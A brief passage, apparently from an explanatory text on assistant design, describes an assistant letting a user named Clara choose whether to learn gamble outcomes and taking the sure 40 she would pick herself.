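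Before the assistant compares the options, a developer could prevent this by letting Clara decide what she will learn. She might want to know every result, even if some hurt. If she would rather not hear what the gamble paid, the assistant can take the sure 40, which is also what she would choose for herself.
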